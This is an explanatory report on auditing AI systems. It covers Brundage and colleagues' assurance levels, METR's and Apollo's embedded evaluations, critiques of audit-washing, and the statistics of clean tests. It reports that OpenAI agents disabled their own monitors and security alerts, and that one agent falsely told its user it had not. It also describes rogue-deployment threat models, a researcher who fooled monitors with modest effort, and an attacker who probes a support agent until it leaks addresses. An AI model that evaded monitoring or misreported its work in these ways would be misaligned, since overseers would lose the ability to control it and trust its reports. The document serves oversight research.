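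They model the audit trail on the aircraft flight recorder, which captures what a system did and the circumstances around it. They want it to cover near misses as well as accidents, citing good evidence that reporting near misses and acting on them improves safety. If the model tries to open the record and the permission check blocks the request, that is a near miss, and a shop that logs only successful disclosures would lose it. The recorder only provides evidence, so investigators still have to interview people and work out what happened.

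To assess adherence, Falco and colleagues proposed turning laws and guidelines into audit rules that a system either meets or fails. This works well for checking whether the permission check blocks an unverified request, but less well for judging whether reviewers are attentive enough. The proposal was untested, and the group acknowledged that it would need trials on real systems.

### OpenAI's agents and their monitors

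In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which AI agents doing internal coding jobs had weakened the software that monitored them. The first happened on 3 October, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). An agent working on a repair switched off automatic alerts to the security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages while searching a workplace chat app's history, and it treated this as a reason to suppress the alerts. OpenAI discovered the second case on 6 October. An agent moving a program removed the program's connection to the monitor to make the program match a reference version, then falsely told the user that it had not.

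Both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards, and both interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken them. The constraint they violated was roughly that an agent must not reduce the monitoring of its own work without approval from someone responsible for that monitoring. In the second case, a tester who only compared the new program with the reference version would have counted the missing monitor as a success.

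An audit could have examined the same kinds of safeguard as in the shop. Most importantly, an auditor could have used a test copy to check whether an agent with the access it needed for a repair could also change the alert settings. If it could, the constraint depended on the agent's judgement about its instructions. The auditor could also have checked whether those instructions made clear that an ordinary task never overrides monitoring, and whether changes to the monitor went to somebody outside the project for approval.

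Staff see no alerts when an agent behaves well, but also none when its monitor is disabled, so a second system that the agent can't alter should raise an alarm if the monitor stops reporting. Since the second agent gave a false account of its work, staff also need to compare agents' reports with an independent record of what the agents changed.

The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. Repeated violations suggest that the company was detecting the problem without correcting its cause, though a single violation may be bad luck. So an auditor would want the date of each case and an account of what the company changed afterwards.

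Another criterion is OpenAI's own policy, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which the company published in September 2026. It is a voluntary framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in which OpenAI's models behave in ways people did not intend. An auditor with access to the internal records could check whether OpenAI had left out any case that met its own standard for disclosure. The company found these two cases and described them publicly within three weeks, so some of its detection evidently worked, but outsiders can't tell how many cases it missed.

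OpenAI said it was making monitoring harder for models to disable and developing evaluations of whether models tend to evade it. The behaviour might be what OpenAI calls "benign" over-persistence, but the company had no satisfying explanation. A permission check that blocks the change would work whatever the cause, but the cause affects how far an auditor should trust the remaining safeguards, because an agent inclined to evade monitoring may find a route that nobody thought to test.

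### Hazards that nobody can list in advance

The support agent has two powers, so the list of its hazards is short. But a general-purpose model may give medical advice in one conversation and write software for a bank in the next. Critics of the method can fairly object that nobody could list all the hazards of such a model, and that an auditor who checks an incomplete list may pass a dangerous system.

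People who favour the method concede much of this. Dobbe calls it naive to expect that engineers can apply these techniques to AI straightforwardly. Bloomfield and Rushby see difficulty from the first steps of safety engineering, which are to describe the environment, state what the system is for and look for hazards where the two meet. A company that sells a general model for others to build on doesn't know what environment the model will be used in.

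They answer that the developers of each application must do this work. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a particular aircraft. Similarly, the shop would analyse the hazards of its support agent, and the model's developer would help by supplying general evidence, such as how reliably the model follows an instruction to withhold information. Vadlamani and colleagues also expect that safety specifications will have to be field-specific before anyone can measure compliance with them.

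A constraint on outcomes also covers causes that nobody foresaw. The permission check withholds the address whether an impostor tricked the model, the model misread its instructions or an update introduced a fault. The shop has to identify the losses it can't accept, which is much easier than predicting everything that could cause them. Bloomfield and Rushby would add more layers of defence in case the guard fails.

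This answer works well for agents whose dangerous actions are easy to recognise, such as opening a record, moving money or changing a monitor. It works less well for open conversation, such as questions about weapons, because violations there are much harder to recognise. A company that offers a general chatbot directly to the public is also the application developer, so it can't pass the analysis on to anyone else.

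Such a company can plan for the worst cases instead. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this plausible and see the safety commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul as an attempt to do it, but they criticise the lack of explanation for how the hazards were chosen. Studies of AI in healthcare, law and education had identified very different hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby propose an open and systematic assessment across many possible uses. The resulting list would be better but still incomplete, so an auditor of a general chatbot could report that particular constraints held but not that the whole system was safe.

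## The case for auditing the whole company with inside access

An auditor who checks only a chatbot's constraints misses the developer's other systems, including some that customers never use. The OpenAI agents that weakened their own monitors in October 2026 were doing internal coding jobs, so testing a released product would not have revealed what they did. In January of that year, Brundage and colleagues had argued that auditors should judge the whole company, because risk also comes from internal use, weak security and how managers decide what to release.

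The proposal applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Auditors would use inside access to verify a company's claims about safety and security, and to compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. According to Fortune (2026), Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes such audits, alongside the paper. Some of his co-authors work at METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate frontier models, so they have a professional interest in the idea.

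Brundage and colleagues expect outside tests to reveal less over time. A company may keep a dangerous model for internal use or offer it only to selected customers. It may also publish less about its safeguards because attackers can read the descriptions. When several models work together, testers can learn little from the final answer about how the models reached it. More capable models may also deliberately mislead testers.

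Outside testing can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that until recently outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then the company may have been using the model internally for a long time. A model with goals its developers did not intend could already have started running unauthorised copies of itself or tampered with its successor.

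### What a company audit covers

Brundage and colleagues propose four categories of risk:

- **Intentional misuse** includes cyberattacks, fraud and weapons development by people using the model.
- **Unintended system behaviour** includes an agent that permanently deletes critical files, or a model that resists human control.
- **Information security** covers the theft of model weights or user data, and sabotage of the model itself.
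- **Emergent social phenomena** are harms that develop as people interact with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm.

The list leaves out broader changes such as economic disruption and the gradual loss of human skills, which are harder to link to one company's actions. It was checked against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, and covered every case that involved frontier AI and did very significant harm. This is a modest check, because a public database can't include incidents that companies kept to themselves or harms that have not happened yet.

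The fourth category also lacks legal criteria in the United States. According to the paper, California's and New York's frontier AI laws do not cover it, and company policies cover it only in part, so an auditor would often have to rely on informal best practice.

A finding can be correct about the system an auditor tested and still give a misleading picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. For example, an auditor might approve the main chatbot and miss an internal tool with much wider permissions. The company might relax a filter after the test, or connect the model to a new tool. A model that refuses a harmful request in one chat might still comply when a user splits the request into innocent-looking pieces. And if thieves can copy the model's weights, they can run it without any of the safeguards the auditor examined.

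The same reasoning can help a company. A model with worrying tendencies may pose little risk if the controls around it are strong, and an auditor who tested only the model would judge the company too harshly.

To avoid these errors, auditors would examine computing hardware and governance as well as models and software. Hardware matters partly because a company that can't account for its computing power may have an undisclosed training run, or may not know what its staff are doing. Governance includes who can delay a release and whether staff feel pressure to approve one. Knowing who wrote a document and what they stood to gain also helps an auditor decide how far to trust it.

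### The four AI Assurance Levels

Audits differ greatly in how much the auditor verifies, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels. A level describes how confident the auditor is in the conclusion, not how safe the company is, so an audit at a higher level could still conclude that a company's safeguards are poor.

**Level 1, limited assurance,** covers one system. The auditor can query several versions of it, read the model's written reasoning and switch off the filters that block some inputs and outputs. The company supplies an overview of its safeguards, an organisation chart and written statements about training, and the auditor interviews a few key staff. The auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. The auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system could reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. More skilful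 testing might still find that it could, and staff might not follow the procedures they described. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other industries would not call this an audit.

**At level 2, moderate assurance,** the auditor draws conclusions mainly from direct evidence. The company provides a partial view of its key models' internals, samples of training logs, records of computing use and past incidents, and its full safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. The auditor repeats some of the company's evaluations, checks that the model under audit is the one customers use, and interviews staff in several departments. The auditor still assumes that the sampled areas are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving the audit team. The auditor might report that the company's test results were reproducible and that it followed its release procedure for a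 particular model.

Level 3, high assurance, gives auditors full access to every model and the authority to examine any system, process or decision. They stay for years and review major decisions as the company makes them. An oversight body receives their unredacted reports, and someone other than the company pays the auditors. The auditors could conclude that the company has done no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. This assumes that the monitoring equipment works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. A reader who expected the company to cheat at every opportunity would still not rely on the result when the stakes were very high.

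**Level 4, very high assurance,** is for that reader. It borrows from the verification of arms-control treaties and could support an agreement between the United States and China. Several independent teams inspect buildings at short notice, take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering, and use cryptographic records that expose any later alteration. They could confirm that a company had kept to agreed limits on training, even if the company had tried to evade the inspections. Their findings would still depend on well-studied cryptography and on the assumption that nobody had invented a completely new way to cheat.

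| Level | Length | Rough cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Achievable, with early pilots done |
| 2 | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| 3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| 4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

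Brundage and colleagues call level 1 the peak of current practice and say that levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. The dates they give for those two levels depend on large investments starting soon. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

### Findings that expire

A finding that a model can't reliably help with cyberattacks may hold only while the model has no tool for running code. If the company adds one a month after the audit, it can still quote the audit, and its customers may not realise that the result no longer applies.

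Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to state the conditions it depends on and the changes that would require a new review. If one of those changes occurs, the finding should be automatically suspended until an auditor has reviewed it again. Similarly, an aviation organisation must apply to amend its certificate if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements.

The timing of each review would depend on how fast its subject changes. Auditors would review governance, safety culture and general security in depth once or twice a year. A new release, a major training run or a serious incident would trigger a separate review of whether the controls worked and the company made sound decisions. Between reviews, software would monitor the filter settings and the model's behaviour, and raise an alert if the system departed from what the auditor had approved. A lead auditor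 would combine the results.

This requires deciding which changes should cancel a finding. Financial auditors have thresholds for the size of error that counts, but AI auditors have not agreed on an equivalent. If every small update cancelled a finding, the audit would never be current, while a lax threshold would let outdated findings stand, which is the problem expiry is meant to solve.

### Government testing and METR's early reviews

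Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. According to Brundage and colleagues, these tests found safety problems that the developers then fixed. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff. It publishes more about its methods and findings than most, but the amount is still limited.

As of January 2026, the deepest access Brundage and colleagues knew of, whether for these institutes, METR or Apollo Research, was still modest and roughly matched what level 1 requires. It consisted of testing through an interface, some internal documents, the models' written reasoning, versions with fewer safeguards, one staff interview and private statements from the company. Evaluators rarely, if ever, saw training data or the models' internal workings.

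Brundage and colleagues count one METR review among the first level-1 audits. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models would sabotage human work, and METR, a nonprofit, reviewed the unredacted version. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk and could say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. But it was critiquing a case Anthropic had put together rather than collecting its own evidence from the start.

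METR did more of its own investigation in February and March 2026, when it assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that AI agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running if the company made a determined effort to shut it down.

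The conclusion about large deployments supports auditing companies, because it depends on what the company can detect and stop as well as on what the model can do. METR had also sent a researcher to work inside Anthropic for three weeks and test some of the systems that monitor its agents. METR reports that the researcher discovered several new vulnerabilities and disabled or fooled monitors with modest effort. An AI agent would have found this much harder, because the models reasoned through hard tasks in writing that a monitor could read. METR judged that monitors would have caught its researcher almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes.

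This reassurance relies partly on the companies' word. METR expected such monitoring to work partly because the companies said they had not deliberately trained the models' reasoning to look readable. METR also expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months, so the finding would apply only for a short time.

The four-company assessment went beyond level 1 by covering several companies, internal models and the systems that monitor them. Level 2 would also require auditors to verify most of the safety case directly, so the assessment probably falls between the two levels. Each company received its own private report, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR.

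### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun receiving this access. Six METR employees got company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions but can remove confidential information.

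Three weeks later, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

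Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which is better than silent editing, but they can't check how METR got from the evidence to its conclusions. That matters because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it. METR was also assessing how fast research was moving, not whether Anthropic had kept to a stated limit, so the assessment was closer to an evaluation than a compliance audit.

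Brundage and colleagues suggest reaching the higher levels by embedding auditors in the company, as regulators do at large banks and nuclear plants. METR's access at Anthropic resembles this, but a regulator doesn't need the company's permission to stay. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objected that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Level 3 requires authority that the company can't revoke, so employee-like access alone doesn't reach it.

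OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that their access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. METR's first assessment covers only OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than auditing.

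Apollo's assessment has the clearest criteria. Six people are to spend four months testing four claims about whether OpenAI's models secretly work against their developers:

1. Training did not reward this behaviour.
2. Strong tests do not provoke it.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will publish two reports, including a list of the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but it can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

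By early December, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about the assessment's scope. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). If Meinke is right, Apollo will have little evidence about the third claim, which concerns what models did after staff began using them. That could lead to the kind of abstraction error that inside access was supposed to prevent.

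*The Launch of AVERI*, by AVERI's founder, Brundage, describes the organization as a think tank that plans some pilot audits but does not intend to become a regular auditor.

### Secrets, cost and too many documents

Inside access gives more people the chance to leak or steal valuable information. An auditor who works for several developers might also carry one company's ideas to another. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show secrets to accountants, security testers and potential buyers. AI companies could have auditors work on site on monitored computers, divide the most sensitive material among different people and impose penalties for leaks. Software can also let an auditor test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the British institute have tried this, but only with small systems not in commercial use.

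These measures protect information from the auditor's mistakes or dishonesty, but they don't settle how much the public should see. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, and publishing a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. An arbitrator would settle disputes over redactions. The METR assessment shows why an arbitrator matters, since Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information.

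Cost is a more serious objection for small companies than for the largest developers, which could easily afford the sums in the table. Brundage and colleagues accept that some start-ups might abandon a product because they could not manage even a basic audit. They would reserve the higher levels of audit for cases where a mistaken conclusion would do more damage, and they hope automation will lower the price. But they expect auditors to need more computing power as models become more dangerous, which could cancel the savings. Their cost estimates are very uncertain. Voluntary audits also put careful companies at a disadvantage against rivals that skip them.

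A company can also overwhelm its auditors with documents, even without meaning to. Six people can't read everything a large developer produces. Brundage and colleagues suggest bringing in specialists under a lead auditor, using software to search the records and interviewing staff about what the documents don't explain. They also recommend random samples of logs, which make it harder for a company to steer auditors towards its best work. Apollo's approach of testing a few precise claims should help too, because auditors then have a reason to ignore most of the files.

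Missing documents are harder to deal with. Someone who turns off a safety feature or carries model weights out of a data centre on a USB stick may leave no record. For such cases, Brundage and colleagues propose protected channels and cash rewards for employees who report what the company has left out.

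## The case that audits can give false assurance

People may be wary of a product that nobody has checked. Sceptics argue that a weak audit can be worse than none, because it can remove that wariness while leaving the danger in place. Some also fear that governments will require audits instead of setting firmer rules.

### Auditing the paperwork

The worry that audits can give false assurance predates AI auditing. In *The Audit Society*, Power argued that audits had spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment because of political demands for accountability, and that these demands were hard to reconcile with what auditors could do. Auditors can't watch every lesson or operation, so they examine the organisation's own controls and records instead. Organisations adapt by writing more procedures and favouring work that leaves a record.

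Suppose an AI developer's policy requires a safety committee to approve each new model. An auditor finds signed minutes for every release and concludes that the company followed its policy. But the minutes don't show whether the committee understood the test results or felt able to refuse approval. Interviewing staff can help, but they can prepare their answers.

A law can have the same weakness. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to assess the risks they create and undergo yearly outside audits. In the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu objected that auditors need only confirm that a platform did the assessment and that its countermeasures fit its own findings. A platform could therefore pass even if it had overlooked a danger.

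Power's thesis has weaknesses. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) discusses criticisms that he had relied too much on Britain, had not explained how the effects of auditing persist, and had tended to "sample on the dependent variable", that is, to choose cases where the effect had already appeared. Such cases can show that audits sometimes become rituals, but not how often they do.

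### Audit-washing

Goodman and Tréhu liken audit-washing to greenwashing, because the company takes credit without doing the work.

Their clearest example is a privacy assessment of Google. When the US Federal Trade Commission settles a privacy case, it often requires the company to hire an outsider to assess its privacy programme. The assessor compares the programme with the company's own goals, not with an external standard. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance. During the period it covered, courts ruled against Google several times, including in cases suggesting that it had broken federal wiretapping law. The assessment may have accurately measured Google against its own goals, but it was a poor guide to whether Google obeyed the law.

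Facebook's civil-rights audit had a different problem, which was that nobody could compel the company to adopt all of its proposals. Facebook commissioned the audit in 2018, under pressure from Congress and civil-rights groups, and it was led by Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union. The final report, in July 2020, called Facebook's decisions to leave up certain posts by President Trump "significant setbacks for civil rights". Facebook promised to adopt more of the auditors' proposals, but not all of them. Goodman and Tréhu see a continuing risk of audit-washing here. But the report produced damning headlines, so the case is better evidence that audits can be ineffective than that they can mislead.

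Even a sound audit can hold companies back if they treat the audited standard as a ceiling and stop improving once they meet it.

### Audits in place of rules

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, makes a broader argument in *Algorithmic Accountability* (2023). It says that audits, impact assessments and laws that give researchers access to company data all prescribe procedures for inspecting and documenting systems, but don't limit what a company may build. A large company can absorb the procedures as a cost of doing business.

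AI Now also argues that these policies shift the burden of finding harm from companies to researchers and affected communities, who have far less money. Companies can still obstruct this work. In August 2021, Meta disabled the accounts of New York University researchers studying political advertising on Facebook.

AI Now cites the industry's enthusiasm for audits as evidence that they displace firmer rules. Microsoft, Google, Meta and others launched their own audit tools, and a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce told a House hearing in 2022 that prescriptive regulation was premature. More recently, Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reported that OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would place outside evaluators inside frontier developers, and that Anthropic and Microsoft have floated similar ideas.

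This shows what companies prefer, but not what lawmakers would have done otherwise. Governments can also do both, as the EU did in its 2024 AI Act, which requires assessments of high-risk systems and bans some uses of AI.

Part of AI Now's case, like Buolamwini's objection to police face recognition, applies even to systems that work perfectly, and it doesn't depend on evidence about audits. AI Now adds that an audit of accuracy or bias can make an unjust system look legitimate.

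### The argument in four steps

The rest of the sceptics' case makes claims that evidence could refute:

1. The criteria are vague, so the company or its auditor can decide what to check.
2. They choose a narrow scope that leaves out serious risks.
3. The company presents the result as a general endorsement.
4. Customers, journalists and regulators then look less closely than they would have without the audit.

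Vague criteria are easy to find. On 29 September 2026 the White House released an accord in which large AI companies agreed to have outsiders assess their safeguards. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complained that the accord doesn't define who may do the assessments or what independence requires, so two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would probably gain from stricter requirements, but the gap matters regardless. Clear criteria may also be hard to write for some subjects. Cathy O'Neil, who founded one of the first algorithm-auditing firms, said she would never audit Facebook because its harms were too diffuse.

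Narrow scope is also a documented problem. Facebook's civil-rights audit covered only the United States, although critics were also attacking the company's record elsewhere at the time. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US civil-liberties group, says New York City's law on hiring tools appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. Audit results can also be overstated. The software company HireVue advertised that its hiring product had passed a civil-rights audit, and critics then questioned the audit's scope and independence.

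The claim about reduced scrutiny has the least support. Courts continued to rule against Google regardless of its assessment. Criticism of Facebook revived in 2021, when disclosures by the whistleblower Frances Haugen exposed many of the shortcomings its auditors had described. But these are famous companies with many critics, and a small seller of hiring software might escape attention more easily. A proper test would compare complaints, investigations and sales at companies that published audits with those at similar companies that didn't. The sceptics have shown that audits can mislead, but without such a comparison they haven't shown that audits usually leave the public worse off.

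### Conditions for useful assessment

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) accepts that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise. But the Center's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most consequential sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or do more to protect AI companies than people.

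These warnings imply that an assessment has to cover the main ways a system could cause harm, including everyday ones. CDT notes that industry proposals mostly address catastrophic risk, which could leave out civil rights violations. The rules must also resist capture, where regulated companies come to control their own oversight, and must not become "regulatory moats" that keep smaller rivals out.

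Audits can also give false assurance when their findings have no consequences. Miranda Bogen, who directs CDT's AI Governance Lab, argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", as Broadband Breakfast reports. Facebook's case supports her argument, since its auditors found serious problems but could not make the company fix them.

The danger that audits will protect companies is greatest if passing one brings legal benefits. Goodman and Tréhu mention that a law could make an audit a condition of immunity from liability. Under such a law, a weak audit would falsely reassure people, and anyone the product injured might also lose the right to compensation.

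### Keeping the criteria current

One reply is that somebody should be responsible for the criteria. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) agree with much of the sceptics' diagnosis. They call current efforts to write audit standards "actively harmful" because these efforts produce many inconsistent standards that soon go out of date. They argue that a standard suited to ChatGPT at its launch in 2022 would have been completely inadequate by the end of 2023, after OpenAI had replaced the underlying model and added images.

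A model can also become more dangerous without changing. In early 2023, outside programmers released AutoGPT, which used several copies of a language model to carry out multi-step plans. According to Manheim and colleagues, no internal audit of the model had tested for this. Similarly, a model that can write programs might pose little biological risk until better software for designing biological molecules becomes available.

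They therefore propose a permanent board to develop and update audit methods, as similar bodies do for accounting. The board would have auditors examine how a company collects data, trains models and monitors them after release, because some faults don't show in the finished product. For instance, an attacker who tampers with training data may leave no visible trace in the model. The board would also promote checks on safety culture, such as the US aviation regulator's assessments of how employees perceive safety at work. People harmed by AI systems would have a say in the standards, along with developers and regulators.

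A board would help most with vague or outdated criteria. It could do less about a company that ignores audit findings, and companies might capture it. Manheim and colleagues acknowledge that capture has happened in drug regulation. Accounting also shows the limits of a board. The United States had an accounting standards board for almost three decades before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, and Congress responded to the collapse by creating another body to oversee the auditors.

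The board's powers would also matter. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, from Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, compares several proposals. Anthropic's would have a US government centre set the safety outcomes that companies must achieve, while OpenAI's would have it set only the audit method. Fathom prefers outcomes because they establish what counts as safe enough. Without them, two auditors could follow the same method and still disagree about whether a company should pass.

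### What a weak audit leaves behind

Another reply is that even a poor audit creates records and duties that other people can use. AI Now concedes that the impact assessments required by European data-protection law leave documents that regulators can use to monitor compliance. A bill proposed in Washington, DC, in 2021 would have gone further by making companies audit their algorithms for discrimination every year, keep records of each decision for five years and report to the attorney general. Goodman and Tréhu think self-auditing might be enough in that case because discrimination law already supplies a clear standard.

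Weak audits can also improve. England's first company auditors had no organised profession, uniform standards or set training. Farley and Lansang (2025) draw on financial auditing to argue that governments should mandate and oversee AI audits by professionals who follow established standards. The precedent is only partly encouraging, because independent audits became standard in US financial markets only in the 1930s, after the 1929 crash, and later reforms also followed scandals.

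### What the alternatives would have to verify

Sceptics would rather rely on firmer measures, but each of these also requires somebody to check facts about an AI system.

| Measure | What it adds | What somebody must still verify |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on a use | A good test score can't excuse the use | Whether a company is doing it anyway |
| Licensing | A company needs approval and can lose it | Whether the system meets the conditions, before and after release |
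| Liability | Injured people can claim compensation | What the system did, whether it caused the injury and often whether the company took reasonable care |
| Government testing | A public body chooses the tests | Whether the tests measure the danger and cover the version in use |

A ban usually requires the least measurement. An inspector enforcing a ban on police face recognition has to find out whether officers use it, but doesn't have to measure how accurate it is for each group. But a ban suits only uses that society is willing to give up entirely, and few people want to ban general-purpose chatbots.

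A licensing authority would need much the same evidence as an auditor. Licensing has the advantage that a company has to wait if the evidence is missing, whereas a company facing a voluntary audit can release its product anyway. Liability gives companies a reason to find problems that no official thought to look for, but it normally works only after someone has been hurt. It also works badly when the victim can't tell that an AI system was responsible, as with a job applicant who never learns why she was rejected. Audit records may be the only evidence she could use.

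AI Now contrasts broad audits with inspections, in which regulators check whether a company broke a specific rule. For example, Australia's competition regulator examined the travel website Trivago's algorithms in a case about whether the site had deceived consumers. Such an inspection is close to a compliance audit. It has a clear criterion, and the regulator can act on the result. AI Now's objection is therefore strongest against audits that lack these features.

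Public auditors can reach unwelcome conclusions. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit found that only three of the nine government algorithms it examined met its published requirements. The auditors had documents, interviews and the agencies' cooperation, which a private company might not offer so readily. Government testers of frontier models would also have to design tests that measure the right thing, which Center for Democracy and Technology researchers describe as "notoriously difficult" for anyone assessing AI.

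## How much tests can show about a constraint

A single violation proves that a system can break a constraint, but a run of clean tests only limits how often violations could be happening. Advocates of outside testing and of inside access disagree partly about how low testing can push that limit, and whether the limit still holds once customers are using the system.

### The limit from a clean test

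Suppose the online shop's support agent breaks its rule against disclosing a record before verification in a fraction p of conversations. The chance that one conversation is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent conversations are all clean is (1 − p)^n. An auditor who has seen n clean tests wants to know which values of p would make that result surprising. By convention, "surprising" means a chance of 5% or less, so the upper limit on p solves this equation:

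(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n.

Drug regulators rely on the same rule. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule sets an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial suffered, since the drug could still cause it.

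For the support agent, 3,000 clean tests give an upper limit of 0.1% on the violation rate. If the agent handles a million conversations a day, that allows up to 1,000 violations a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but 3,000 tests aren't enough to distinguish between these possibilities.

| Clean tests | Upper limit on the violation rate | Violations this allows in a million conversations |
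|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

One violation among the 3,000 tests would raise the limit to about 0.16%. No number of tests without a violation can lower it to zero, so testing alone cannot confirm that the agent will never disclose a record. Somebody has to decide what violation rate is tolerable, and that rate may be very different for disclosing a home address than for issuing a mistaken refund.

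### When the limit fails

The calculation assumes that the auditor draws independent test conversations at random from the same mix as real ones, that the system doesn't change, and that the auditor recognises every violation. Some departures from these assumptions are easy to correct for. For example, if the auditor catches only half of the violations, the limit doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

A change in how people use the system is harder to allow for. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car tested mostly on clear roads and then used in a snowy region. The tests may have included too little snow to reveal a fault that occurs there on nearly every trip.

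The support agent could fail in the same way. Suppose it discloses an address whenever a message contains a forwarded delivery email, and 1 in 10,000 test conversations contains one. A set of 3,000 tests then has a 74% chance of including no such email. If the shop later starts accepting enquiries by email and 5% of conversations contain a forwarded delivery notice, the agent will disclose 50,000 addresses a day. That is 50 times the limit of 1,000, which was correct for the old mix of conversations.

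An attacker deliberately breaks the assumption. A man looking for his former partner, for example, doesn't choose his messages at random. If one doesn't work, he tries another, and once he finds wording that works, he can reuse or share it. The agent might fail in only one in ten million ordinary conversations and still fail almost every time for him.

Red-teamers search for failures as an attacker would, but their success rate doesn't show how often ordinary customers will encounter the same failures. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes this trade-off and proposes a method for finding severe failures while also estimating their probability. The estimate applies to a mix of prompts fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover an attacker who departs from that mix.

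Srivastava also proves that, in the worst case, adapting questions to earlier answers may not help. If the inputs that trigger a violation make up a fraction ε of all inputs and follow no pattern, an auditor who asks m questions has at most an m × ε chance of hitting one, even if the auditor chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. Most faults probably follow more of a pattern. An agent that violates a constraint when someone claims there is an emergency will tend to do the same for similar claims, and an experienced tester knows to try them. The worst case matters most when somebody has hidden the trigger on purpose.

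### Right once and right every time

Tests that resemble each other aren't independent, so a large number of them can seem like stronger evidence than they are. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently 18 AI models answer easy questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote 136 families of four closely related questions and asked each model every question six times. From the answers, they estimated how often a model would get all sixteen answers right if asked each of the four questions in a family four times.

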